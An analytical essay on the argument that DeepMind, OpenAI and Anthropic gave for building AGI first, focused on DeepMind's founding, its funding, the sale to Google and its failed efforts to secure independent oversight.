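# The "We Are the Good Guys" Story at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the AI Race

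## The argument for building first, and how it is documented

The founders of DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) gave much the same reason for starting their organizations. They said that powerful AI was coming, that it could do enormous harm, and that someone less careful might build it first. They concluded that people who took the danger seriously should build it themselves.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, in 2023. Hassabis runs the combined unit, Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

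Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, of Tesla and SpaceX, started OpenAI in 2015 with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several other researchers. It began as a nonprofit. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, a company whose board must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, and that a nonprofit technically still controls it. OpenAI has put off its stock-market listing. Brockman said in November 2026 that he thought the company would be ready in 2027 (Reuters, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*, 2026).

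Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president. It too is a public benefit corporation, and it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint most of the board.

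The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic each had a particular rival in mind. According to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind, and Amodei left OpenAI saying that it had become too commercial. The columnist thought that such declarations often came from a wish to claim the moral high ground over competitors. DeepMind and OpenAI had both presented themselves as careful, but within about six years the founders of a newer company were portraying each of them as careless.

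All three companies aim to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Anthropic's documents more often use the terms "transformative AI" or "powerful AI" for roughly the same thing. The "frontier" means the most capable AI models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them. Because the frontier keeps moving, a company has to keep training stronger models to stay there.

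Racing dynamics are the pressure on competing developers to spend less time on safety because each fears that another will finish first. Two newspaper editors with the same unconfirmed tip face a similar pressure. Each would like a second source but suspects that the other will run the story tonight, so both print early, even if neither is careless. In November 2026, Altman told a conference that the AI companies were in a "race dynamic in the fog of war", which he called "a bad thing", NPR reported.

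### The argument in five premises

The founders' shared reasoning, or the responsible-actor argument, rests on four premises that its defenders usually state and a fifth that they usually leave out:

1. Somebody will build AGI, whatever any one group decides.
2. If careful people stay out, a less careful group is likely to build it first.
3. We would build it more safely than that group would.
4. A place at the frontier lets us affect the outcome.
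5. Our entry will not speed the others up much.

If all five hold, the careful group should build AGI first, or at least stay level with the leaders. Altman gave the first two in a May 2015 email to Musk, with Google as the group to beat. The shortest company version is a sentence in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and conduct Anthropic wants from its model Claude. Anthropic described its work there as "a calculated bet" and argued that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

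That sentence depends heavily on the word "regardless", which makes a claim about what everyone else will do. No single company can check that claim, and the companies' own work helps make it true. The claim is also only about whether AGI arrives, not when. Someone can accept that AGI is certain to arrive and still care a great deal about whether it takes ten years or twenty, because that is the time available for making it safe. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said the company might have preferred a transition over centuries but had to prepare for the outcome it anticipated. It also conceded that the company's whole picture of rapid progress might be wrong, and that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development".

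The less careful group in premise 2 has changed over time. For OpenAI it was Google, and for Anthropic it was OpenAI. By September 2026 Amodei was writing, in an essay NPR quoted, that a decision not to build could place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". DeepMind's founders at first hoped to have no serious rival, so for them the premise was about whoever might appear later. A critic can object that a company will always have some less careful group to point to, so the argument would never give it a reason to stop. The defence is that the description may have been accurate each time. Which of these is right depends on the facts about each rival.

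The people who make the comparison in Premise 3 are comparing themselves with their competitors, and outsiders have little evidence for checking it. The columnist in Mint asked the companies how many people they employed on safety but got no figures. He or she then turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It counted 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. Anthropic had 119 of them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but again declined to supply their own. Anthropic added that all its key teams worked on safety. A headcount drawn from public sources is a crude measure, and even if the industry total is low, one company could still be more careful than the rest.

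Founders promise at the start to be careful, but the test comes years later, when the company has investors and rivals. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that once a company has public shareholders, safety decisions that hurt its profits will move its share price and give investors reason to apply pressure. Amodei responded to this worry on the day of the listing by saying that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. He had more reason than anyone to make that promise, and only Anthropic's later conduct can confirm it.

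Premise 4 covers two ways of having an effect, through research and through influence. In *Core views*, Anthropic argued that many of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers limited to small models could neither study those dangers nor test those methods. It added that access to somebody else's model is not enough for much of this work, because a team has to train and alter models itself. A leading company may also have influence, since rivals may copy its safety practices and governments may listen to it. Neither research nor influence requires the careful company to finish first, so a company that is only among the leaders can still rely on the premise, even long after it has lost any hope of building AGI alone.

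The fifth premise matters because a careful newcomer is also one more competitor. Researchers have built formal models of such races, but simple arithmetic with invented figures is enough to show the problem. Suppose that AGI from the existing developers would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and AGI from the newcomer a 10% risk. The newcomer has one chance in three of finishing first. Its entry then lowers the total risk only while the risk from the other developers stays below 25%, since

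⅓ × 10% + ⅔ × 25% = 20%,

which is where things stood without it. If the extra competition hurries the others past 25%, the world would have been safer had the newcomer stayed out. With only one chance in ten of winning, the limit falls to about 21%, and there is hardly any room for hurrying anybody. The sum can also go the other way. If the others copy the newcomer's precautions, their risk drops below 20%, and its entry helps even if it never wins. And all of this assumes that the newcomer's own 10% stays put once it is racing too, which is generous.

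So the case for entering depends on how much doing so accelerates AI development, which the usual statement of the argument leaves out. Anthropic came closest to putting this in writing. *Core views* warns against a situation in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies", and presents a difficult trade-off between that danger and letting safety researchers fall far behind the frontier. Anthropic also said that it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It treated acceleration as a danger to manage, but did not claim to have shown that the danger was small.

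### Three kinds of source

Private documents from the time are the best evidence of what the founders said to one another before they knew how things would turn out. Most of the available ones come from one lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, which brought years of emails and text messages into the court record. SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Musk had donated $38 million to OpenAI and sued in 2024, claiming that the company had broken the understandings on which he gave the money. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, an issue of Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that reprints technology executives' correspondence from public records, includes the full text of several of the messages, among them Altman's email of May 2015.

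Many of these documents are weaker evidence because people fighting a lawsuit chose them. In *Musk vs. Altman*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Musk was asking for more than $130 billion, and his lawyers wanted exhibits that made Altman look faithless. Within days of the first filing, OpenAI published Musk's own emails, which showed him backing a for-profit company and insisting that it raise "billions" (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024). Later that year OpenAI published more messages with its own commentary between them, including a November 2015 note in which Musk suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. The emails may well be genuine, but they could still mislead because of how they were presented or because of what neither side had an interest in showing.

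Editors then select again. The exhibit index in Internal Tech Emails' *The Tech Emails Files* gives only one striking line from most exhibits, such as Musk's December 2018 remark that OpenAI's probability of being relevant was "0%". A reader who sees only that line cannot tell whether Musk was making a considered forecast, venting or bargaining.

Private messages may not be frank either. Altman's email of May 2015 went to Musk, a very rich man whose help he wanted. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman about who would control a planned new company, and admitted that "We did not speak our full truth during the negotiation", according to the text reprinted by Internal Tech Emails. Earlier messages from that negotiation may therefore not be plain statements of belief.

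The trial did not resolve these questions. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year time limit, and the judge agreed. The jurors did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict does not establish whether OpenAI kept to its founding purpose.

The lawsuit also makes the record uneven, because no court case has made public as much of DeepMind's or Anthropic's founding correspondence. This is part of why OpenAI's founders can look more calculating than those of the other two companies.

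Public documents of the time include launch announcements, OpenAI's Charter of 2018, Anthropic's *Core views* and the companies' filings with regulators. Their dates and wording are fixed, and they are the best evidence of what a company promised. But the companies wrote them to win talent, money or trust, and the emphasis shifts with the audience. In the share prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, for example, Anthropic (2026) warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society", a passage NPR quoted. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, read the whole filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, and that the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so as to sound like a normal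 business. Both observations can be right, since securities law gives a company good reason to disclose a risk even if it says little about it.

Public promises can also be loose. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said that Anthropic's filing left the company wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it was benefiting society. A promise this loose is hard to break, so people can learn less from a company keeping it.

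Later accounts, such as interviews, testimony and biographies, describe meetings, quarrels and reasons that the documents leave out, but hindsight and rivalry influence them. Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI essentially came about because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The conversation may have gone just as he described, but he was recounting it more than ten years later, while suing OpenAI. He had also launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and OpenAI has argued that he sued to help xAI, according to PBS.

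Five books by journalists matter most here. Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021) follows the researchers behind modern AI and the companies that hired them. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) compares Altman and Hassabis. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) is a biography of Altman, who gave her interviews for it. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is a much more hostile history of OpenAI, written without the company's cooperation. The fullest account of DeepMind is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), based on over thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis.

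Such access provides details no outsider could get, but it also means that much of the story relies on Hassabis's own memory. Mallaby tried to correct for this by talking to Hassabis's detractors and rivals, including Sutskever and Suleyman, who was by then estranged from Hassabis. They have their own reputations to protect, so their accounts need checking too. An account of an event is more credible when friendly and hostile witnesses agree on it, and more credible still when an email from the same week supports it.

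## DeepMind's founding and sale, 2010–2014

Before he had a company to promote, Shane Legg was warning people about AGI in lectures and on a blog where he answered readers' questions. His statements from that time are the best evidence of what DeepMind's founders believed at the start. There is less evidence about Demis Hassabis in those years, and much of it comes from interviews he gave more than a decade later.

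Hassabis had been a child chess prodigy and had run a video-game studio that folded before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. He led DeepMind until August 2026 and is now its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Hindustan Times' *Sir Demis Hassabis*. Legg had finished a thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008 and was a researcher at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for computational neuroscience at University College London. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, cared more about practical uses. According to a *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography in the newsletter Millicosm (2026), Legg talked about radically longer lives, while Suleyman learned from nurses that they needed better pagers.

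Mallaby told Mounk, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that Hassabis and Legg met at "a safety lecture", but it is unclear which one. Legg lectured at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October 2009, and around the same time he gave a talk at the Gatsby Unit on the "singularity", the idea that machine intelligence will one day race beyond human control or understanding. According to the encyclopedia article *Shane Legg*, the two men first met at University College London in 2009, which fits the Gatsby talk better. Nothing places Hassabis at the Birkbeck lecture, but it is the better record of what Legg was telling people.

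### Legg's warnings, 2009–2011

About fifty people attended the lecture at Birkbeck. Two days later, Wood (2009) wrote it up in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, concentrating on the last of the 43 slides.

Legg started from three guesses about the early 2020s: desktop computers would do a million billion calculations a second, researchers would have powerful learning algorithms of the same kind as deep belief networks (an early form of today's neural networks), and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. If so, many groups would be building AGI modelled on the brain, and the promising ones would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than their desktops. A program that was almost at human level on a desktop might then become superintelligent quite suddenly, with unpredictable results. Legg also expected there would still be no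 practical theory of "Friendly AI", meaning a way to design AI that stays safe however intelligent it becomes.

This scenario involves many groups, none of which knows how to make AGI safe, but it doesn't require any of them to be reckless. In Wood's account, Legg did not argue that a better group should get there first. Wood himself suggested moving researchers from AGI to Friendly AI, which he thought very hard, or looking for reasons why AGI might take longer, which he thought reckless to rely on.

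In December, Legg (2009) predicted in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that roughly human-level AGI would most likely arrive in 2025. His average estimate was later, 2028, because he thought a long delay more likely than a very early arrival. He gave a 90% chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036. In the comments, a reader named Carl Shulman challenged his confidence and pointed out that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, disagreed strongly. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right," which suggests he did not want AGI to come soon.

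In 2011, a year after DeepMind's founding, Legg told an interviewer that he saw a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe in the meantime. The interviewer also asked how likely badly built AI was to cause human extinction. Legg put the chance of extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He thought prolonged human suffering was unlikely, because he expected that a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so efficiently.

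These are startling numbers from someone whose company was trying to build the machine, and Legg gave part of his reason for building it in the same interview. Asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before solving AGI, he called it a chicken-and-egg problem. He said people did not yet agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so most abstract analysis of its safety would be shaky. Anthropic made a similar case twelve years later when it argued that safety researchers need to study the most capable models. One reader of the interview objected that researchers could try to understand AGI without building it, by mapping out possible designs and checking which were safe before trying any. Legg's answer works only if they would learn too little that way, which nobody could show in 2011.

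He also worried about an arms race. He said too few people took the danger seriously, but by the time mainstream researchers did, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start one. So a DeepMind founder had described such a race, without naming a particular rival, four years before OpenAI existed.

Legg's forecast has also been steady. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he still gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. He may be wrong, but he did not make up the date to impress an investor.

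### One team and no rival

Hassabis's answer to the danger was to gather the best researchers in a single project, so that nobody outside it could seriously compete. The team could then take its time over the last and most dangerous steps, and scientists would decide when the system was safe enough to use.

In a passage quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis imagined "a band of elite scientists in a secluded research center". The idea drew partly on *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted child who trains on a remote space station to save humanity, and partly on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Mallaby says it came up periodically in conversation. UnHerd's *Demis Hassabis* (2026) adds that Hassabis alluded to the Manhattan Project while bringing researchers together to form DeepMind. In other interviews he preferred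 the Apollo programme.

Both comparisons are odd for a plan meant to avoid a race. The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared a German bomb, and Apollo was a race with the Soviet Union. Both projects also had government funding, and the Manhattan Project had wartime secrecy. DeepMind was a London start-up that could not forbid others to work on AGI, so its plan depended on talented people choosing to join and rich people choosing not to fund a second team.

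Legg had doubts about something similar before the company began. In a 2009 blog post, he criticized the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit that worked on AI risk, for what he took to be its view that only one centrally coordinated project, aiming at a provably correct design, could produce anything safe. He thought relying on a single project would almost certainly fail. He proposed a parent organization that would fund several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and develop general safety ideas in the meantime. Once one team got close, the focus would turn to making its design as safe as possible.

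Legg's scheme can be reconciled with the single-project plan, since one organization could house all the competing teams. But Legg wanted variety because nobody knew which approach would work, whereas Hassabis's idea emphasized having no competition. Legg's timing is also risky, because a parent organization that waits for serious progress before concentrating on safety has to recognize that moment when it comes, and in his own Halloween scenario the last step happened suddenly.

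Neither man yet claimed to be safer than anyone else. Mallaby told Mounk that Musk and Altman's early talks about OpenAI, by contrast, were about being "more safe than DeepMind". DeepMind's founders feared a crowd of unprepared groups, but few such groups existed yet. This makes their version of the argument less self-serving than the later ones, because they had no particular competitor to disparage. It also makes it more important to ask whether DeepMind accelerated AI development, since a company that enters an almost empty field may do more to start a race than one that joins a crowded field.

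DeepMind's plan to gather the best people ran into trouble while it was still independent, because it couldn't match Google's money. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two of his students put their tiny company up for auction. DeepMind bid $10 million, about all it could raise, and Google won with $44 million, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese essay on DeepMind's history. Hassabis also tried and failed to recruit one of the students, Ilya Sutskever, who later became OpenAI's chief scientist.

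### The investors

Raising money for AGI was eccentric in 2010. That August, according to JPT's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spoke at a conference in San Francisco about ways of building it. Legg had brought him into the circle around the Singularity Summit, an annual gathering of people who expected superhuman AI. There, according to the Millicosm *Book Review*, Legg introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Peter Thiel, the investor who funded much of that circle.

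Huxiu reports that Thiel invested $2.3 million for nearly half the company, which would have valued it at about $5 million. The figure needs some caution because the essay's writer, who works at a Chinese AI lab, drew on the biography and a documentary and calls the result mostly gossip. The writer adds that Thiel did not believe in AGI and invested because he liked bets that other people thought foolish. The LessWrong *Book review*, drawing on Mallaby, similarly says that DeepMind appealed to Thiel in 2010 partly because it was so contrarian, and that by late 2012 he would invest no more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer found it bizarre that anyone could think AGI mainstream in 2012.

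Thiel's motive matters for the single-project plan because an investor who likes unfashionable bets has no reason to make only one. His firm, Founders Fund, also backed Vicarious, another AGI start-up. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, a forum post from the time, described a hypothetical in which Vicarious's $15 million round set off $450 million of similar projects over ten years. If a third of that money went to basic research, it would fund about 1,500 person-years of work, with no strong incentive to make any of it safe. The figures were tiny by later standards, but they show that people close to this circle could already see how money raised for one AGI company might bring in others.

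Among DeepMind's investors, Musk was the one who gave safety as his reason. He met Hassabis through Thiel in 2012 and, by Huxiu's account, invested $5 million because he thought such an important tool should be in responsible hands. Hassabis pitched DeepMind to him as a Manhattan Project, with Hassabis as its Oppenheimer. The comparison was unsettling to offer someone worried about safety, since the Manhattan Project led to the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but Musk may have taken it mainly to mean that serious people were in charge. Within three years, he had come to fear Hassabis himself.

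Other investors came in later. Huxiu attributes $13.6 million of the $25 million DeepMind raised in 2013 to Solina Chau, who was investing for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has said that his fund invested in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. As far as the accounts of the funding show, none of these investors promised the founders that they would back only one AGI project, which was the promise the plan most needed.

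### The sale to Google

By 2013 Hassabis was spending about half his time looking for money. "I was fed up with scrambling around," he told Mallaby, in a passage Hindustan Times quotes. Founders Fund kept wanting him to justify what he considered "the biggest thing of all time". Google could supply the computers he needed, and that autumn the two companies began discussing a sale.

Musk seems to have helped Google notice DeepMind by accident. According to both reviews of Mallaby's book, Musk boasted about his stake to Google's Larry Page. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (Knowles, 2026) describes a bidding war that followed between Musk, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, and Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin. Google paid $650 million in 2014, of which Hassabis received $136 million. DeepMind stayed in London, and Hassabis could pursue more or less what he liked. The company had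 no products, and The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026), which gives the price as £400 million, concludes that Google was buying Hassabis.

Facebook offered more money. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Hassabis turned it down after talking to Zuckerberg, who did not seem to him to understand that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. This counts in Hassabis's favour, as he gave up money for an owner who took AGI seriously. It is weaker evidence that he cared about safety, because someone who mainly wanted to build the technology would want a buyer who understood its potential power just as much.

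Musk also tried to buy DeepMind early in 2014, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity. Why he failed is less clear. The LessWrong reviewer notes that Mallaby says little about the reasons, and that other accounts conflict over whether Musk or Google offered DeepMind more independence. The reviewer's best guess is that computing power was the deciding factor. Google could plainly provide it, while Musk, without Thiel's backing, might have struggled to raise the money. OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that an AI company can raise enormous sums without selling itself outright, but nobody had done that in 2014.

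The Millicosm *Book Review* recounts that Hassabis did not fully trust a large corporation with AGI, so he bargained for autonomy and an oversight committee as conditions of the sale. The committee was to ensure that Google used the technology ethically and safely, and Suleyman pushed hardest for it. News reports at the time of the sale mentioned an ethics board, and Hassabis later said that Google had also agreed to keep DeepMind's work out of military use. Hassabis invited Musk to join the committee, partly to soothe him after his failed bid. The committee met at SpaceX in August 2015, a few months before Musk helped start OpenAI.

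The terms changed the single-project plan. DeepMind now had the computers and a better chance of hiring the best people, but a listed company owned the project, and scientific control over AGI depended on that company honouring a promise about a committee. A founder who thought safety mattered most might still have accepted, since DeepMind could not influence much without money. But the deal made sense only if the committee had real authority over DeepMind's owner.

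### What the founders said at the time

Documents from 2009 to 2011 clearly show that Legg thought AGI was coming within decades, that it might kill everyone, and that a race would make things worse. He said so to strangers under his own name, when doing so could have hurt his academic career. He wrote in the comments under his December 2009 post that most AGI researchers he knew avoided the term in their papers for fear that colleagues would label them cranks.

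Evidence from the time shows that Hassabis wanted to build AGI. He told a San Francisco audience in 2010 that he was interested in building it, and he pitched DeepMind to investors on that basis. The more protective parts of the story (the secluded centre, the hope of having no rival, his distrust of Google) come mainly from Mallaby's 2026 book. By then Hassabis had been losing ground to OpenAI for years, and a story in which he wanted one careful team and others spoiled the plan was attractive to tell.

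UnHerd's reviewer of Mallaby's book thought Hassabis had grown used to telling a certain set of stories about himself. *The Infinity Man*, an essay in the newsletter The Chip Letter, argues that the book leaves readers believing Hassabis can be trusted, but that this does not settle whether anyone should be doing such risky work. The book's harshest testimony comes from Suleyman. According to The Critic, he was dismayed at how easily Hassabis could dissemble in front of employees, though the two were estranged by the time Suleyman spoke to Mallaby.

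Still, Hassabis did not make up the safety story afterwards. He chose a co-founder who had been talking publicly about extinction, and he almost certainly knew that. The press reported on the ethics board in 2014, before OpenAI existed to compete with DeepMind for a reputation. If he said little about catastrophe in public, fear of looking like a crank would explain it as well as indifference would, particularly since he was trying to hire academics.

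The early record does not support the stronger claim that safety was the reason for founding DeepMind. Recalling the choice of Google, Hassabis said he had thought that he would get a great many computers, "and then I'll solve intelligence." He bargained for safety in the sale, but by his own account it was not why he looked for a buyer.

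## DeepMind's attempts to secure outside oversight inside Google, 2015–2026

On paper, DeepMind's founders obtained strong oversight in the sale. JPT reports that DeepMind was to operate as a separate entity from Google. 9to5Google, drawing on a magazine profile of DeepMind, reports that the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created".

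This was a remarkable agreement for Google to sign, but the company gave up little at the time because the clause about AGI had no effect until AGI existed. Somebody would also have to decide that a particular system counted as AGI, and a company making money from a system has good reason to decide that it doesn't.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The oversight board met only once, in August 2015, when Musk hosted it at SpaceX, his rocket company. Page, Hassabis, Google's then chairman Eric Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others attended, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk. Musk's chief of staff told Isaacson that Musk left convinced that the people from Google did not intend to limit their own power.

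The people in the room disagreed about whether there was a danger to oversee. Page, who by Musk's account had called Musk a "specieist", ran the company the board was supposed to restrain. The board also could not use its one major power, which was to make decisions about AGI, because no AGI existed.

Musk could not have stayed on as an overseer in any case. In May, three months before the meeting, Altman had emailed him about starting a rival lab, and in December they announced OpenAI, with both as co-chairmen. An overseer would have needed to see DeepMind's unfinished work and ask about its plans, which DeepMind could hardly share with a competitor's co-chairman. Hoffman was among OpenAI's first donors, so within four months of the meeting, two of the outsiders who attended were backing another lab.

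The May email came before the meeting, so Musk seems to have been giving up on Google before he saw that it would not accept oversight, though the meeting may well have hardened his view. Any board of this kind would also have been hard to staff, because in 2015 few people took AGI seriously enough to spend time overseeing it, and those who did were also the most likely to start or fund a lab of their own.

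### Project Mario

DeepMind's founders then tried to negotiate a stronger arrangement directly with Google, an effort they called Project Mario. Most of the evidence comes from Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, and some comes from Olson's reporting and book. Hassabis cooperated with Mallaby, so DeepMind's side of the talks is better documented than Google's.

The founders proposed a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent members. If the board decided by simple majority, either company would have needed at least two of the independent members to win a dispute with the other, such as one over whether to release a system DeepMind considered risky. But if both companies wanted to go faster, their six votes would have been enough to overrule the independent members. Much would also have depended on who chose the independent members and who could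 remove them.

Even so, the proposal is good evidence that the founders wanted more than freedom from Google, since a board on which they held three of nine seats could have stopped them too.

In 2016 the talks produced a term sheet, a usually non-binding summary of a deal's main terms. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive since 2015, objected. He later described Google as having been "an AI-first company since 2016" in *Google DeepMind*, a 2023 note to staff that he published with Hassabis. A chief executive reorganizing a company around AI will not readily give outsiders the deciding votes over its best AI lab. Google had also bought DeepMind outright and was covering its losses.

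The founders responded by planning to leave and raise $5 billion, nearly eight times what Google had paid for the company. Hoffman pledged $1 billion, but they still needed another $4 billion, more than any independent AI lab had ever raised. Even with the money, they could not simply buy back what Google owned. Many researchers might have followed the founders out, but Google would have kept its computers, which were the main reason Hassabis had sold.

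They did not carry out the plan, and the talks went on. The founders wanted DeepMind to become what they called a "global interest company", with a duty to the world as well as to its owner. One of their ideas was to use a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). They reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on. In the same years, OpenAI's founders, who already had a nonprofit, were discussing how to add a for-profit company.

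In 2018 DeepMind presented slides to Alphabet's board arguing for both a sprint toward AGI and oversight of it. In them, DeepMind quoted Vladimir Putin, who had said in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

These two requests worked against each other. DeepMind's founders had once hoped to have no serious rival, but they were now quoting Putin to argue that a possible rival was a reason to hurry, and people in a hurry tend to find oversight a nuisance. A director who took the quotation seriously could also have concluded that if leadership in AI mattered that much, Alphabet would be foolish to loosen its hold on the lab most likely to provide it. The founders could answer that AI was too important for one company to control, but they would have been saying this to that company's directors.

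A later term sheet put the sum at $15 billion, three times what the founders had planned to raise for their departure, but that deal also collapsed.

In April 2021, Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that the effort to negotiate a more autonomous structure was over, according to the report Slashdot quoted on 21 May. The Verge Today dates the announcement to late April and reports that Google rejected DeepMind's plea. The Wall Street Journal's podcast *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* also reports that Google ended the talks.

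On the same call Hassabis said that an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses, and that most of the board's members would be senior Google executives. Those executives would have a majority on their own, whereas under the nine-member plan Alphabet would have needed to persuade two outsiders.

Google had a fair case for refusing. It had funded DeepMind for seven years, its executives answered to directors and to the law, and nobody had elected Hassabis's independent members either. But none of that resolves the founders' original worry about what a company would do with AGI when its commercial interest conflicted with everyone else's safety. A review board of the company's executives is least likely to help in that situation.

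### ChatGPT and the merger with Google Brain

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business, as *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) recounts. *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Hassabis responded, "This is war".

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit. Alba and Love (2023) called the merger the company's latest move to keep from falling behind in the AI race. In his memo to staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) wrote that building more capable AI "safely and responsibly" required "greater speed", closer collaboration and simpler decision-making. He also promised products that would improve billions of lives.

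He later gave a more practical reason. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), he said that even Google did not have enough computing power for two frontier projects, so the two groups had to pool their people and machines to build Gemini, Google's main family of models. This is believable, and it undercuts the idea that DeepMind could have done the same work alone on $5 billion. It also means that by 2023 the lab could not have stayed at the frontier without giving up what remained of its independence.

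The memo also announced a Scientific Board, led by DeepMind's research chief Koray Kavukcuoglu, to oversee the unit's progress and direction. Five insiders, including Hassabis and Legg, would choose its members from across the merged organizations. Such a board is sensible for a large lab, but its role was to decide what to research, and none of its members was responsible for rejecting plans on the public's behalf.

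Hassabis got part of what he had imagined in 2010, with many of the world's best AI researchers now working on one project under his leadership. But he had wanted to bring them together to remove the pressure to rush, and Google did it because a rival was ahead. By 2026 he was telling Fortune he was proud of "getting the shipping culture going" at Google, which meant taking calculated risks and releasing things quickly. He said he hoped DeepMind was balancing this with being thoughtful and rigorous.

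The defence of all this is that a lab without a competitive model has little say over how anyone builds AI. That may be right, and Hassabis plainly thought Google's models had to be among the best. But the same argument can justify any pace of development, because a lab can always say it needs to catch up a little more before it has the influence to slow things down.

### The weapons pledge

In 2018, after an intense backlash over a defence contract called Project Maven, Google adopted AI Principles that included a commitment not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. This was a wider promise than the ban on military use that Hassabis said he had obtained in the sale. Google removed the commitment in February 2025.

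Hassabis defended the change in Google's *Responsible AI*, a post he wrote with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They wrote that "a global competition" for leadership in AI was under way and that democracies should lead it. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They also noted that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology. The post does not mention weapons. In place of the old ban, they promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and to assess whether the benefits of particular work "substantially outweigh" its risks.

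Their argument is respectable. Democratic governments will use AI for defence whether or not Google sells it to them, and a supplier that worries about misuse may be better than one that doesn't. This is the responsible-actor argument again, applied to arming a state instead of building AGI. But the old rule gave outsiders something definite to check, namely whether Google was building AI for weapons. The new one leaves Google to weigh the benefits and risks of its own contracts.

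In the same month, Hassabis told Axios that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep safe (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). He thought rules would work only if most nations agreed to them, and saw agreement becoming less likely. This view is compatible with thinking that democracies must not lose the race, but if races make AI more dangerous, a race is a poor reason to remove a safeguard.

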